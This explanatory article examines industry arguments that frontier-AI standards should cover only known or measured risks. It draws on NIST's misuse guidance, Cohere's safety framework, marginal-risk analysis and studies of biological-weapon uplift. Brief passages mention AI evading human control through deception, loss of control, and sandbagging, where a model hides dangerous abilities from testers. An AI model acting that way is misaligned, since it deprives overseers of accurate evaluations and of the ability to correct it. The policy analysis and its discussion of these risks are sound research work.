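# Industry objections to catastrophic-risk standards for frontier AI: the "real-world risk" argument and its critics

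## Government standards for AI and who comments on them

The "real-world risk" argument is that standards for artificial intelligence should address risks that are known, measured or observable today, and should not centre on speculative ones. Technology companies and trade associations have made this argument to governments in letters and formal comments. Critics, including academic researchers, safety organisations and some AI companies, answer that rare, severe dangers also need measurement, and that a rule limited to observed harm acts too late. The industry is divided. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, while the Consumer Technology Association and other trade groups lobbied against it.

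In the United States, much of the debate is over draft documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies argue over these documents even though following them is voluntary.

### What a standard is and how it comes to bind

A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting the thread on a bolt so that a nut from another factory fits. Standards for AI mostly describe procedures, such as how a developer should test a model, what records it should keep and who should approve a release.

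Voluntary guidance has a single author, often a government agency, which may consult widely but decides the final text itself. Nobody has to follow the guidance. A consensus standard comes from a committee at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, where companies, governments and others negotiate a text and vote on it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Firms may ignore it or pay an auditor to certify that they comply. A law binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can punish a breach.

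Voluntary guidance can acquire some of the force of law. A bank or government department that buys software can require the supplier, by contract, to follow a named framework. In a negligence suit, the injured party's lawyer can offer published guidance as evidence of what a reasonably careful firm does. Legislatures also write such guidance into statutes. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, gave companies a defence if they followed NIST's risk framework, and a 2025 Texas law contains a similar provision. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety policies. A trade group that objects to one sentence in a voluntary document may be thinking of how that sentence could later be used in a contract, lawsuit or statute.

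### NIST and the comment process

NIST, a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce, cannot fine AI companies or ban their products. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides AI risk work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks in context), measure (test and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them). The framework applies to hiring tools as well as chatbots, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. In July 2024 NIST added a companion on generative AI. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* says the companion centres on 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers can take. Other agencies have produced versions for particular sectors, including one for financial services that the Treasury issued in February 2026, with 230 control objectives, according to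 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

Before it finalizes a document of this kind, NIST usually publishes a draft, announces it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and takes written comments from anyone until a deadline. Staff then revise the text and may open a second round. The number of comments for or against a change does not decide the outcome. The law requires agencies to respond to significant objections when they make binding regulations, but generally not when they issue voluntary guidance. Still, NIST depends on outsiders for much of its knowledge of how companies build and sell AI. NIST's fact sheet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists the needs that US industry expresses among the things that drive the agency's AI work, alongside mandates from Congress and presidential orders.

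### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of chlorine beside a town. Harm is the injury or loss itself, such as burns to the townspeople's lungs from leaked gas. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, say one leak in a thousand years, and severity is its size, say ten thousand deaths. The glossary of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines risk as a composite measure of a harm's probability and magnitude.

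In the simplest version, an analyst multiplies the yearly chance of an accident by the number of people it would kill. A chlorine tank with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a leak that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of ten deaths a year, the same as a dangerous road that kills ten people every year. The road's deaths show up in the accident statistics at once, but the tank has about a 99% chance of going ten years without a leak.

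A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in early 2023. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help. Each law or study sets its own threshold for how large the harm must be, in deaths or dollars.

### NIST AI 800-1, a draft on misuse

NIST addressed severe risks most directly in a document called NIST AI 800-1. It originated in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform at a high level, or could easily do so after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security,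 the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The US AI Safety Institute, then a new unit within NIST, took on the drafting.

The institute limited the guidance to deliberate misuse, excluding accidents, bias and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). The drafters included both a harm that had not yet happened, a biological weapon made with a model's help, and harms that already occur, such as sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people.

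A developer that followed the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), would start before training the model. It would list threat profiles, each naming a type of attacker, the ability the attacker would want from the model and the malicious task. For each profile, it would estimate how much the model would help compared with other tools, how often attackers might try, and how much damage a success would do. It would set a threshold of unacceptable risk and forecast the new model's abilities from those of similar models. If the risk from theft of the model exceeded the threshold, the developer would adjust or halt development until it had that risk under control. After training, it would test for the dangerous abilities and have a red team of experts attack the safeguards as an adversary would. It would widen access only once the risk was within its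 tolerance, then watch for misuse and publish regular reports.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) argued that the draft treated all dual-use models as alike, and asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. NIST published a second draft in January 2025 that kept the seven objectives in substance and loosened several of the practices under them.

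| Subject | Draft of July 2024 | Draft of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, taking account of the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Baseline | Compare the model's help with that of other tools | Make the same comparison, now under the name "marginal risk" and as part of the document's scope |
| Forecasts | Estimate capabilities from similar models that someone has already tested | Estimate them from deployed models, and collect data on how often people misuse those models |
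| Red teams | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Weigh independence along with expertise and other factors |
| Release | Widen access only when misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling | Decide in light of the safeguards available; where they fall short, consider changing or delaying |

Some changes in the second draft moved towards the industry position. NIST asked developers to compare their past predictions with the actual effects of deployed models. It also conceded in a footnote that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, which partly addresses SIIA's complaint. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes openly available models, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. But NIST kept severe and unobserved harms in the document and added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse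 and on cyberattacks. In both drafts, it also advises developers to consider a larger margin of safety for risks that are "more severe or less certain". This advice treats uncertainty about a grave harm as a reason for more caution, which is nearly the opposite of a rule that sets speculative risks aside.

In the first draft, NIST acknowledged that the relationship between a measured capability and its potential for harm is often unclear, because an attack may also need equipment, a means of distribution and practical work in the physical world. A company can cite this passage to argue against basing requirements on laboratory tests, and a researcher can cite it to argue for funding better tests.

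Several groups that commented on the second draft did not sell AI products. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university biosecurity centre, submitted *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil-liberties organisation, also filed a comment. The Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, praised the draft as structured and pragmatic in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

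NIST does not appear to have finalised the guidance, NIST AI 800-1. The latest step listed by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, is the close of comments on 15 March 2025. On 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the document. NIST has since published other papers in the same series, including NIST AI 800-4.

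### Who speaks for industry

BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. SIIA's members sell software, data, specialist information and educational technology. TechNet is a network of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and state capitals. The US Chamber of Commerce represents firms of every size and industry, so many of its members deal with AI mainly as customers.

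Two newer bodies deal only with AI. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 with universities and smaller companies. Its purpose is to promote open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same year to work on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

A standard on catastrophic risk would affect these members very unevenly. The large frontier developers already test whether their models can help with weapons under their own policies, so a common standard may add little to their costs, and it would require their rivals to do the same work. A company that builds payroll software on another company's model has no biologists on staff, and may fear that a customer's contract will require such tests. Once an open model's weights are public, its developer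 cannot monitor their use or withdraw them, so guidance that relies on these measures is a poor fit for publishers of open models.

Trade group memberships also overlap. Microsoft belongs to both BSA and the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta belongs to both the Forum and the AI Alliance, so a group's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks.

A letter of 12 February 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shows what many of these firms want from a standard. The department was preparing to change the AI Risk Management Framework to fit the Trump administration's agenda, and ten associations asked it to keep the core structure, Business Software Alliance's *Industry Groups* (2026) reports. BSA, SIIA and TechNet signed, along with groups representing carmakers, cable and wireless companies, and consumer-electronics firms, and the American Bankers Association, which calls itself the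 voice of a $26.1 trillion banking industry. They praised the framework as "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based" and pointed out that companies had invested heavily in implementing it.

These associations were defending a government standard to an administration that favours deregulation. Their members evidently value a stable text that customers recognise and that lets members decide how much risk is acceptable. In the quoted passages, the associations take no position on catastrophic risk, and neither the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Alliance nor the US Chamber signed the letter. The letter therefore shows broad support for voluntary and flexible standards, but not that the same firms would oppose a voluntary standard on severe misuse.

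### The institute's changes of name

The unit that drafted NIST AI 800-1 has since been renamed twice. In June 2025 Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed more or less the same: evaluating models, working with companies on voluntary standards and serving as their contact in government. After an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name now used in *Super intelligence*, NIST's overview of its AI work.

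The institute's consortium also dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2026, when it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It is a forum of companies, universities and other organisations that began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. It still covers severe misuse, as one of its six new task groups is on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to judge how much the consortium does.

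The centre's independence is now in question as well. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The following month, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A fuller Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre is meant to test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

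## The case for limiting standards to known, measured or observable risks

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, built the real-world risk argument into its safety policy, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, first published on 11 February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models.

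The twelve companies disagree about which risks belong in such a policy. According to METR's comparison, eleven of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, cover the risk of AI helping people develop biological weapons. The twelfth, Cohere, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. NVIDIA covers both kinds of risk, listing large-scale unlawful discrimination beside weapons and cyberattacks. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote "We are not focused on speculative risks" and promised to work on the practical problems that businesses and governments have with AI today.

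### The argument as premises

Cohere wrote about its own products. Applied to standards in general, and put as strongly as possible, its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A standard needs evidence. Its purpose is to give customers and auditors confidence that safeguards work, so it should require only what someone can check with present methods.
2. Research on catastrophic capabilities does not yet supply that evidence. The studies use immature methods that outsiders often cannot inspect, and many lack a clear threat model, which is an account of who would do what, with what help, to cause the harm.
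3. Risk depends on context. The same model is more or less dangerous according to who can use it, what data it can reach and what controls surround it.
4. Therefore assurance should cover risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold that requires extra safeguards for any model reaching a certain score on a virology exam. A model would get the same score whether it was open to anyone on the internet or ran on a bank's private servers, where named employees used it to search loan files. On Cohere's reasoning, the exam measures something about the model but very little about the risk at the bank. The bank would learn more by testing whether the tool leaks the loan files.

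Cohere calls long-term risks important to consider and does not claim that catastrophes are impossible. It asks for better methods of assessing these risks, objecting in particular that studies of biological risk look at access to information and neglect the other steps needed for an attack. Its argument is therefore about how much the research could support in early 2025, and better research could weaken it.

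Because the argument depends on context, it is harder to extend from one company to a national standard. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. A standard for frontier models would cover consumer chatbots too, so Cohere's reasons for setting a risk aside may not hold for a company with millions of anonymous users. A defender could answer that a standard should let each developer assess its own context, as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does. But such a standard would not exclude catastrophic risk, because each developer would decide whether to include it, and some would.

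### How the business setting lowers the ratings

Cohere first asks what harm a model's abilities could cause, then rates the likelihood and severity of that harm in the setting where customers use the model. It gives four examples with ratings it calls illustrative.

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | A hiring manager uses the model to summarise CVs | High | High |
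| Insecure code | A company's programmers use the model to write code | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks the model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The first two harms can occur without bad intent. A manager can pass over a good candidate because of a summary they don't know is slanted. Cohere says it gave the "high" rating because there is a large body of research on the harm. That research is good evidence that the problem is real, but a customer cannot learn from it how often its own hiring tool would discriminate.

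The other two harms require a malicious user. Cohere rates them as unlikely because employers typically control what staff may do with company tools. An employee who asks for malware through a work account risks being caught and dismissed, while a stranger using a public chatbot has less to fear. This reasoning is plausible, but Cohere cannot always check that these controls work. In a fully private deployment, it has no access to the customer's data and relies on the customer to watch for misuse. Cohere has also released the weights of some models for non-commercial research, and an employer's controls do not apply to a person who downloads them.

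Cohere keeps child abuse material and malware in the table despite their low likelihood, presumably because the harm would be so severe. In an office, help with a biological weapon would get similar ratings of low likelihood and very high severity, so the table doesn't justify leaving it out. Cohere leaves it out because of its premise about immature research.

### Four meanings of "speculative"

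People call a risk speculative when the harm has never happened, it is improbable, nobody has measured it, or nobody can explain how it would come about. Cohere's policy includes a version of each reason. It describes catastrophic risks as ones that people speculate will arise when models reach certain abilities, says Cohere concentrates on highly likely risks, and criticizes the research for lacking developed empirical methods and clear threat models.

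These complaints are independent of one another. A new bridge has never collapsed, but an engineer can calculate the load that would bring it down. Any particular airline flight is very unlikely to crash, but investigators have studied many crashes in detail. A factory chimney without a sensor may emit a lot of poison or none. Doctors measured the link between smoking and lung cancer before they understood how smoke causes tumours.

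Each complaint also calls for a different remedy. If nobody has measured a risk, a government can pay for tests. If a risk is improbable but grave, more tests may only confirm that, and the regulator still has to decide how much protection to require. If nobody can explain how the harm would occur, someone has to write down the steps so that experts can criticize them. Researchers can't know what evidence would satisfy a company that calls a risk speculative without saying which sense it means.

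The complaint about threat models has support from critics of Cohere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the twelve companies' policies and found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI, for example, set out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity score for its scenarios. However, publishing a detailed route to a biological weapon is dangerous, so developers may have better threat models than they publish. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, which is a fair objection to basing a public standard on such models.

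### Four risks under the three words

Cohere's criterion has three parts, "known", "measurable" and "observable", but its announcement uses "measured" instead of "measurable". "Measured" covers only risks that somebody has already chosen to test. If the criterion includes any risk that somebody could test, a developer cannot escape the requirement by declining to run the test.

Here, a risk is "known" if researchers or investigators have documented it, "measured" if someone has quantified it, and "observable" if someone looking for it today could detect it. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

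| Risk | Known | Measured | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring summaries | Yes | Yes, by comparing summaries of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | Yes, though in a private deployment only the customer can look |
| Malware | Yes | In part: testers can score the code, but can seldom trace a victim's losses to a model | Yes, where the developer can see users' requests |
| Help with a biological weapon | In part: experts know the route in outline, but there is no public record of an attack that used a model's help | In part: testers can score a model's answers, but not the chance of an attack | The model's ability is; the attack is not, until it is under way |
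| Loss of control | Disputed | In part: testers can score abilities such as self-replication, but have no accepted estimate of the overall chance | Warning signs are; the full harm is not |

Cohere joins its three criteria with "or", so read literally, a risk needs to meet only one. Help with biological weapons would then qualify, because developers were measuring it before Cohere published its policy. METR reports OpenAI's finding that its 2024 model o1-preview could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats, which put the model at "medium" on OpenAI's own scale. If a risk had to meet all three criteria, and only completed harms counted as observable, biased hiring would qualify, malware would be doubtful, and the other two risks would not qualify.

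Which risks such a standard would cover depends on whether the evidence must show that a model has a dangerous ability, that someone has tried to misuse it, or that someone has been harmed. For malware, Cohere accepts evidence of ability. Its example is a user who prompts a model for code that could spread malware, and it names no victim. It is hard to see why the same kind of evidence should not be enough for biology.

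A defender can answer that malicious code is fewer steps from harm than instructions for a pathogen. A criminal can run the code within minutes of receiving it, while a person with the instructions still has to do the practical work of making the pathogen. This is a reasonable ground for giving a biology test less weight, but it concerns the number of steps between ability and harm, which is not what "known", "measured" and "observable" mean.

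Tests may not reliably detect the risk of losing control of an AI system. Stelling and colleagues note that a system might conceal dangerous abilities from its testers, which researchers call sandbagging. A clean result on a malware test is decent evidence that a model writes poor malware, but if the model can recognise a test, a clean result is weaker evidence that it would stay under control.

### The rule for releasing a model

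Cohere considers a new model safe enough to sell when its tests show "no significant regressions" from previously launched versions, a standard it calls its "bright line". The chief scientist, acting for the chief executive, makes the final decision.

The rule has practical advantages. A customer that has built a product on one version learns that the next does no worse on the same tests. Anyone with both sets of results can check the comparison, and Cohere does not have to say how much risk society should accept.

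However, the rule sets no absolute level of safety. If a model complies with 20 of every 100 requests for malware, its successor can do the same and pass. If the successor is better at programming, those 20 programs will do more damage, even though the score is the same. Small declines could also add up. A drop of one percentage point might not count as significant, but ten in a row would lower the score by ten points. Cohere could prevent this buildup by comparing each model with the best earlier one, but its policy does not specify that.

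The rule also cannot detect changes that Cohere does not test for. One named benchmark, BOLD, measures bias in the text a model writes about different groups of people. A new model could match the old one on BOLD while becoming far better at planning work with dangerous microbes. The rule would not flag better science skills because it checks for declines in performance, not improvements.

Cohere adds tests over time. Its red team once reworded the safety instructions to see whether the model would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into a new test and ran it on later versions. It also hires outside firms to try to break into the software packages that contain its models, and some customers run their own tests. These steps widen what the regression rule can catch, but they start from realistic business uses, so they are unlikely to lead to a biology test.

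OpenAI also measures models against a baseline, but a fixed one. For biological and chemical weapons, it asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Many small gains will eventually add up to meaningful help, whereas under Cohere's rule each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. But "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, and Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies define their thresholds in similarly vague terms.

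### "Foreseeable" and "demonstrable" risks

TechNet, the network of technology executives, uses a broader phrase than Cohere. In a March 2025 letter about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it wrote that any AI regulation should focus on "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" (TechNet, 2025). Negligence law also uses foreseeability, with courts asking what a careful person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. A shopkeeper who leaves a cellar door open can be liable to the first customer who falls in. Under TechNet's wording, a rule can cover a harm that has never happened if careful experts expect it.

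Elsewhere in the letter, TechNet takes a more restrictive position, supporting new AI laws only where current statutes fall short and people are likely to suffer "demonstrable and tangible harm". But it also asks the government to support better measurement of frontier models' capabilities in national security areas, and accepts "narrowly tailored requirements" for the models most likely to pose significant risks in those areas. Its position is therefore compatible with a standard on biological weapons, provided it applies to few models.

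In October 2025 TechNet wrote to the White House science office that new AI-specific rules should come only where "demonstrable gaps" in existing law remain after agencies have clarified and coordinated it. TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends rules based on measured outcomes, such as requiring a self-driving car to match or beat the safety record of human drivers. Cars crash often enough to produce such a record, and most crashes kill few people or none. A developer cannot build a comparable record for engineered epidemics, because the first one might be the catastrophe that the rule was meant to prevent.

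Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the government that legislation is necessary only when a risk is "unique to AI systems" and absent when humans or ordinary software do the same task, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*. This test would oddly exclude biased hiring, the best-documented harm in Cohere's table, because human recruiters also discriminate. METR discussed catastrophic risks at length in the same consultation.

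The US government adopted similar vocabulary when it turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the centre to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable", but its examples include biological and chemical misuse, which are absent from Cohere's table, so the term is not limited to harms that have already happened. The department presumably meant dangers that testers can demonstrate in a model before anyone is harmed.

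The list does not mention loss of control or nuclear weapons, though "such as" leaves room for additions. The limit to demonstrable risks also applies only to the centre's testing. The department separately told CAISI to help industry write voluntary standards, and did not set the same limit for those standards. The testing has continued. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies who test models for national security risks, and reports that the group was still expanding in May 2026.

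The three phrases sound alike but differ in whether they cover biological weapons. Cohere's wording, as Cohere applies it, excludes them. The Commerce Department's wording includes them by name, and TechNet's includes them if experts can reasonably foresee the danger.

### Cohere's score in a review of twelve policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. One researcher did the initial marking for three groups and another did the fourth, then two more checked all the marks.

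| Group of criteria | Anthropic | Median | Cohere | Best mark on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 16% | 7% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 17% | 5% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 21% | 12% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 7% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 8% | 54% |

Anthropic came first and Cohere last. No company scored well, and the researchers call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. They scored only the published policies, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

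Cohere's low mark partly reflects the original disagreement. The criteria call for a policy that covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control, sets thresholds for each danger, and promises a pause if safeguards fall short. SaferAI argues that some harms from AI could be irreversible, so developers may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines did. A company that rejects this reasoning will lose marks under many headings, so the marks don't establish which side is right. Cohere received the highest mark of the twelve on the one criterion that closely matches its own approach, which is to set priorities by likelihood and severity.

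The disagreement does not explain the whole gap. The governance criteria include a board committee for risk, a risk officer, internal audits and protection for employees who report problems. A company worried only about biased hiring and insecure code could have all of these. If Cohere had matched the best governance practice of its peers and changed nothing else, its total would have risen to about 25%, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI.

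SaferAI also criticizes Cohere for not explaining how it decided to leave out weapons and autonomous AI research, or what would change its mind. This criticism holds even if Cohere's premises are true. A company that sets a risk aside because the studies are immature could say how good a study would have to be to change that decision.

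## Marginal risk and the evidence on biological weapons

Cohere did name one thing that studies of biological risk should do: compare language models systematically with other sources of information, such as the internet. That comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = (probability of the harm with the model − probability without it) × severity

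Suppose the yearly chance of a terrorist epidemic that kills a million people is 10 in 100,000, and a new model raises it to 12 in 100,000. Expected deaths rise from 100 to 120 a year, so the model's marginal risk is 20 expected deaths a year.

The formula assumes that the model changes only the chance of the attack. If the model also made the attack deadlier, an analyst would have to subtract the expected loss without the model from the expected loss with it. If the attack killed 1.5 million people with the model's help instead of a million, the expected loss with the model would be 180 deaths a year, and the marginal risk would be 80 instead of 20.

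### The debate over open models in 2024

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through an argument about open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defined the marginal risk of an open model as how much it increases harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. Its 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

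They proposed a six-step procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. An analyst describes the threat, works out how large the risk is without open models, and assesses how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

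Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought the added risk was low in a few cases, such as using models to find software flaws, because automated tools already did this. For the rest, they asked for more studies. If nobody has measured the added risk, it could be large or small.

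In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the same department as NIST, built its report on open models around the same idea. It counted a risk from a powerful model with public weights as marginal only if that risk exceeded the risk from each of the following: a similar closed model; search engines, other non-AI technology and less powerful AI; and open models that people could already download.

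NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not mandate restrictions. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult". One reason is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might come only after its release.

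Most of the organisations that commented to NTIA endorsed the concept of marginal risk. They included Microsoft, Meta, BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, but also the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They disagreed about what should follow from it. BSA wanted policymakers to consider specific measures only once they understood the marginal risk better. Databricks, a data and AI company, argued that developers should be free to release open weights even at the frontier. The Johns Hopkins centre accepted the concept too and later filed comments on NIST's misuse guidance, so we can't tell from an organisation's support for marginal risk whether it wants a standard on catastrophic misuse.

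### Two requests to NIST

In comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse, two groups asked the agency to follow NTIA. The AI Alliance complained that the draft told developers to add safeguards without adequately weighing a model's benefits or marginal risk. Jung (2024) made a similar case in *Comments of TechFreedom*, on behalf of the technology policy think tank.

Jung wrote that the draft ignored marginal risk, but he conceded that two of its practices involved comparing an upcoming model with existing ones, which he called "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis". He also objected that the draft did not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and that some of its safeguards, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version, are impossible once people have downloaded the weights. He asked NIST to write separate guidance for open and closed models.

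Both groups quoted NTIA's warning against placing "unduly stricter" limits on open models than on systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Neither quoted the sentence that follows, where NTIA adds that it is not necessarily wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

NTIA's test also only partly applies to AI 800-1. NTIA was asking whether open weights need special treatment, so it reasonably set aside any risk that open and closed models share. AI 800-1 covers both kinds of model, so if NIST set aside shared risks too, its guidance would omit any danger present in every frontier model. The comparisons with older technology and with earlier models still apply.

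The two groups got the concept they had asked for in NIST's second draft, but it did not remove biological weapons from the guidance.

### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk is measured against conditions just before a release, and each release changes those conditions. Suppose five models come out in turn, and each adds 20% to the existing risk. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to 120, 144, 173, 207 and 249. Each developer can truthfully report a modest increase, yet the total risk is now about two and a half times what it was. Cohere's rule of comparing each model with its predecessors has the same weakness.

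The obvious remedy is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does when it compares biological and chemical weapons risk with the tools available in 2021. The fifth developer could reasonably object that it shouldn't have to answer for what the other four did. Their models are already out, and if they are open, nobody can recall them, so holding back the fifth would leave the risk at 207, not 100.

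That objection is sound when a government is deciding about one release, but much weaker when NIST is writing a standard, because a standard applies to all five developers. A standard that limited the total rise to 50% over the original level would have required extra safeguards from the third release onwards, while one that applied the same limit to each step separately would not have required them for any of the five.

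A marginal-risk estimate can also go out of date even if no new model is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it merely copies abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it warns that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow, since others can train the model further and weaken its safeguards. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical for anyone who gets past the safeguards. It recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations.

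### The choice of comparator

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, 7% with the best open model available, and 8% with a new model. The new model adds three percentage points over the internet alone and one over the existing model. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to publish the smaller one.

The right comparator depends on the decision. A customer or regulator deciding about the new model alone needs the one-point figure, which measures what changes if that model is released. A government deciding how much to spend on defences against biological attack needs the three-point figure, because it has to cope with the combined effect of all the models.

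Comparisons between models should consider what an attacker could extract from each, including by tricking a closed model or retraining an open one to remove its safeguards. If two models know equally much about biology, but one is closed and its developer blocks dangerous questions, an attacker can get less out of the closed one. The open model then adds more risk than a comparison of test scores would suggest.

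### Cohere's complaint about the biology studies

Cohere objected that the biology studies lack a systematic comparison with the internet and neglect "entire risk chains beyond access to information". It linked to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) as support. Three of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab. The others included Kapoor and Bommasani, along with researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

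A risk chain is the series of conditions that must all be met for an attack to succeed. Someone has to want to do harm, form a plan, find the information, make the biological agent, test it and release it. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding the information and a 1% chance of doing everything else, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that guaranteed that the attacker found the information would raise this only to 1%. A model that also helped in the laboratory could raise it much further.

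Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues ran one in 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the research institute RAND each published one in 2024.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Three groups of three or four students | No | Potential for help |
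| RAND | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant help |
| OpenAI | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant help |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", with significance unclear |

According to the source Cohere cites, three of the four studies therefore made the comparison that Cohere said was missing. Cohere could still argue that the comparison was not made "systematically", because the studies used different participants, models and scoring. Its other criticism is stronger, because all four studies examined information and planning, and none tested whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

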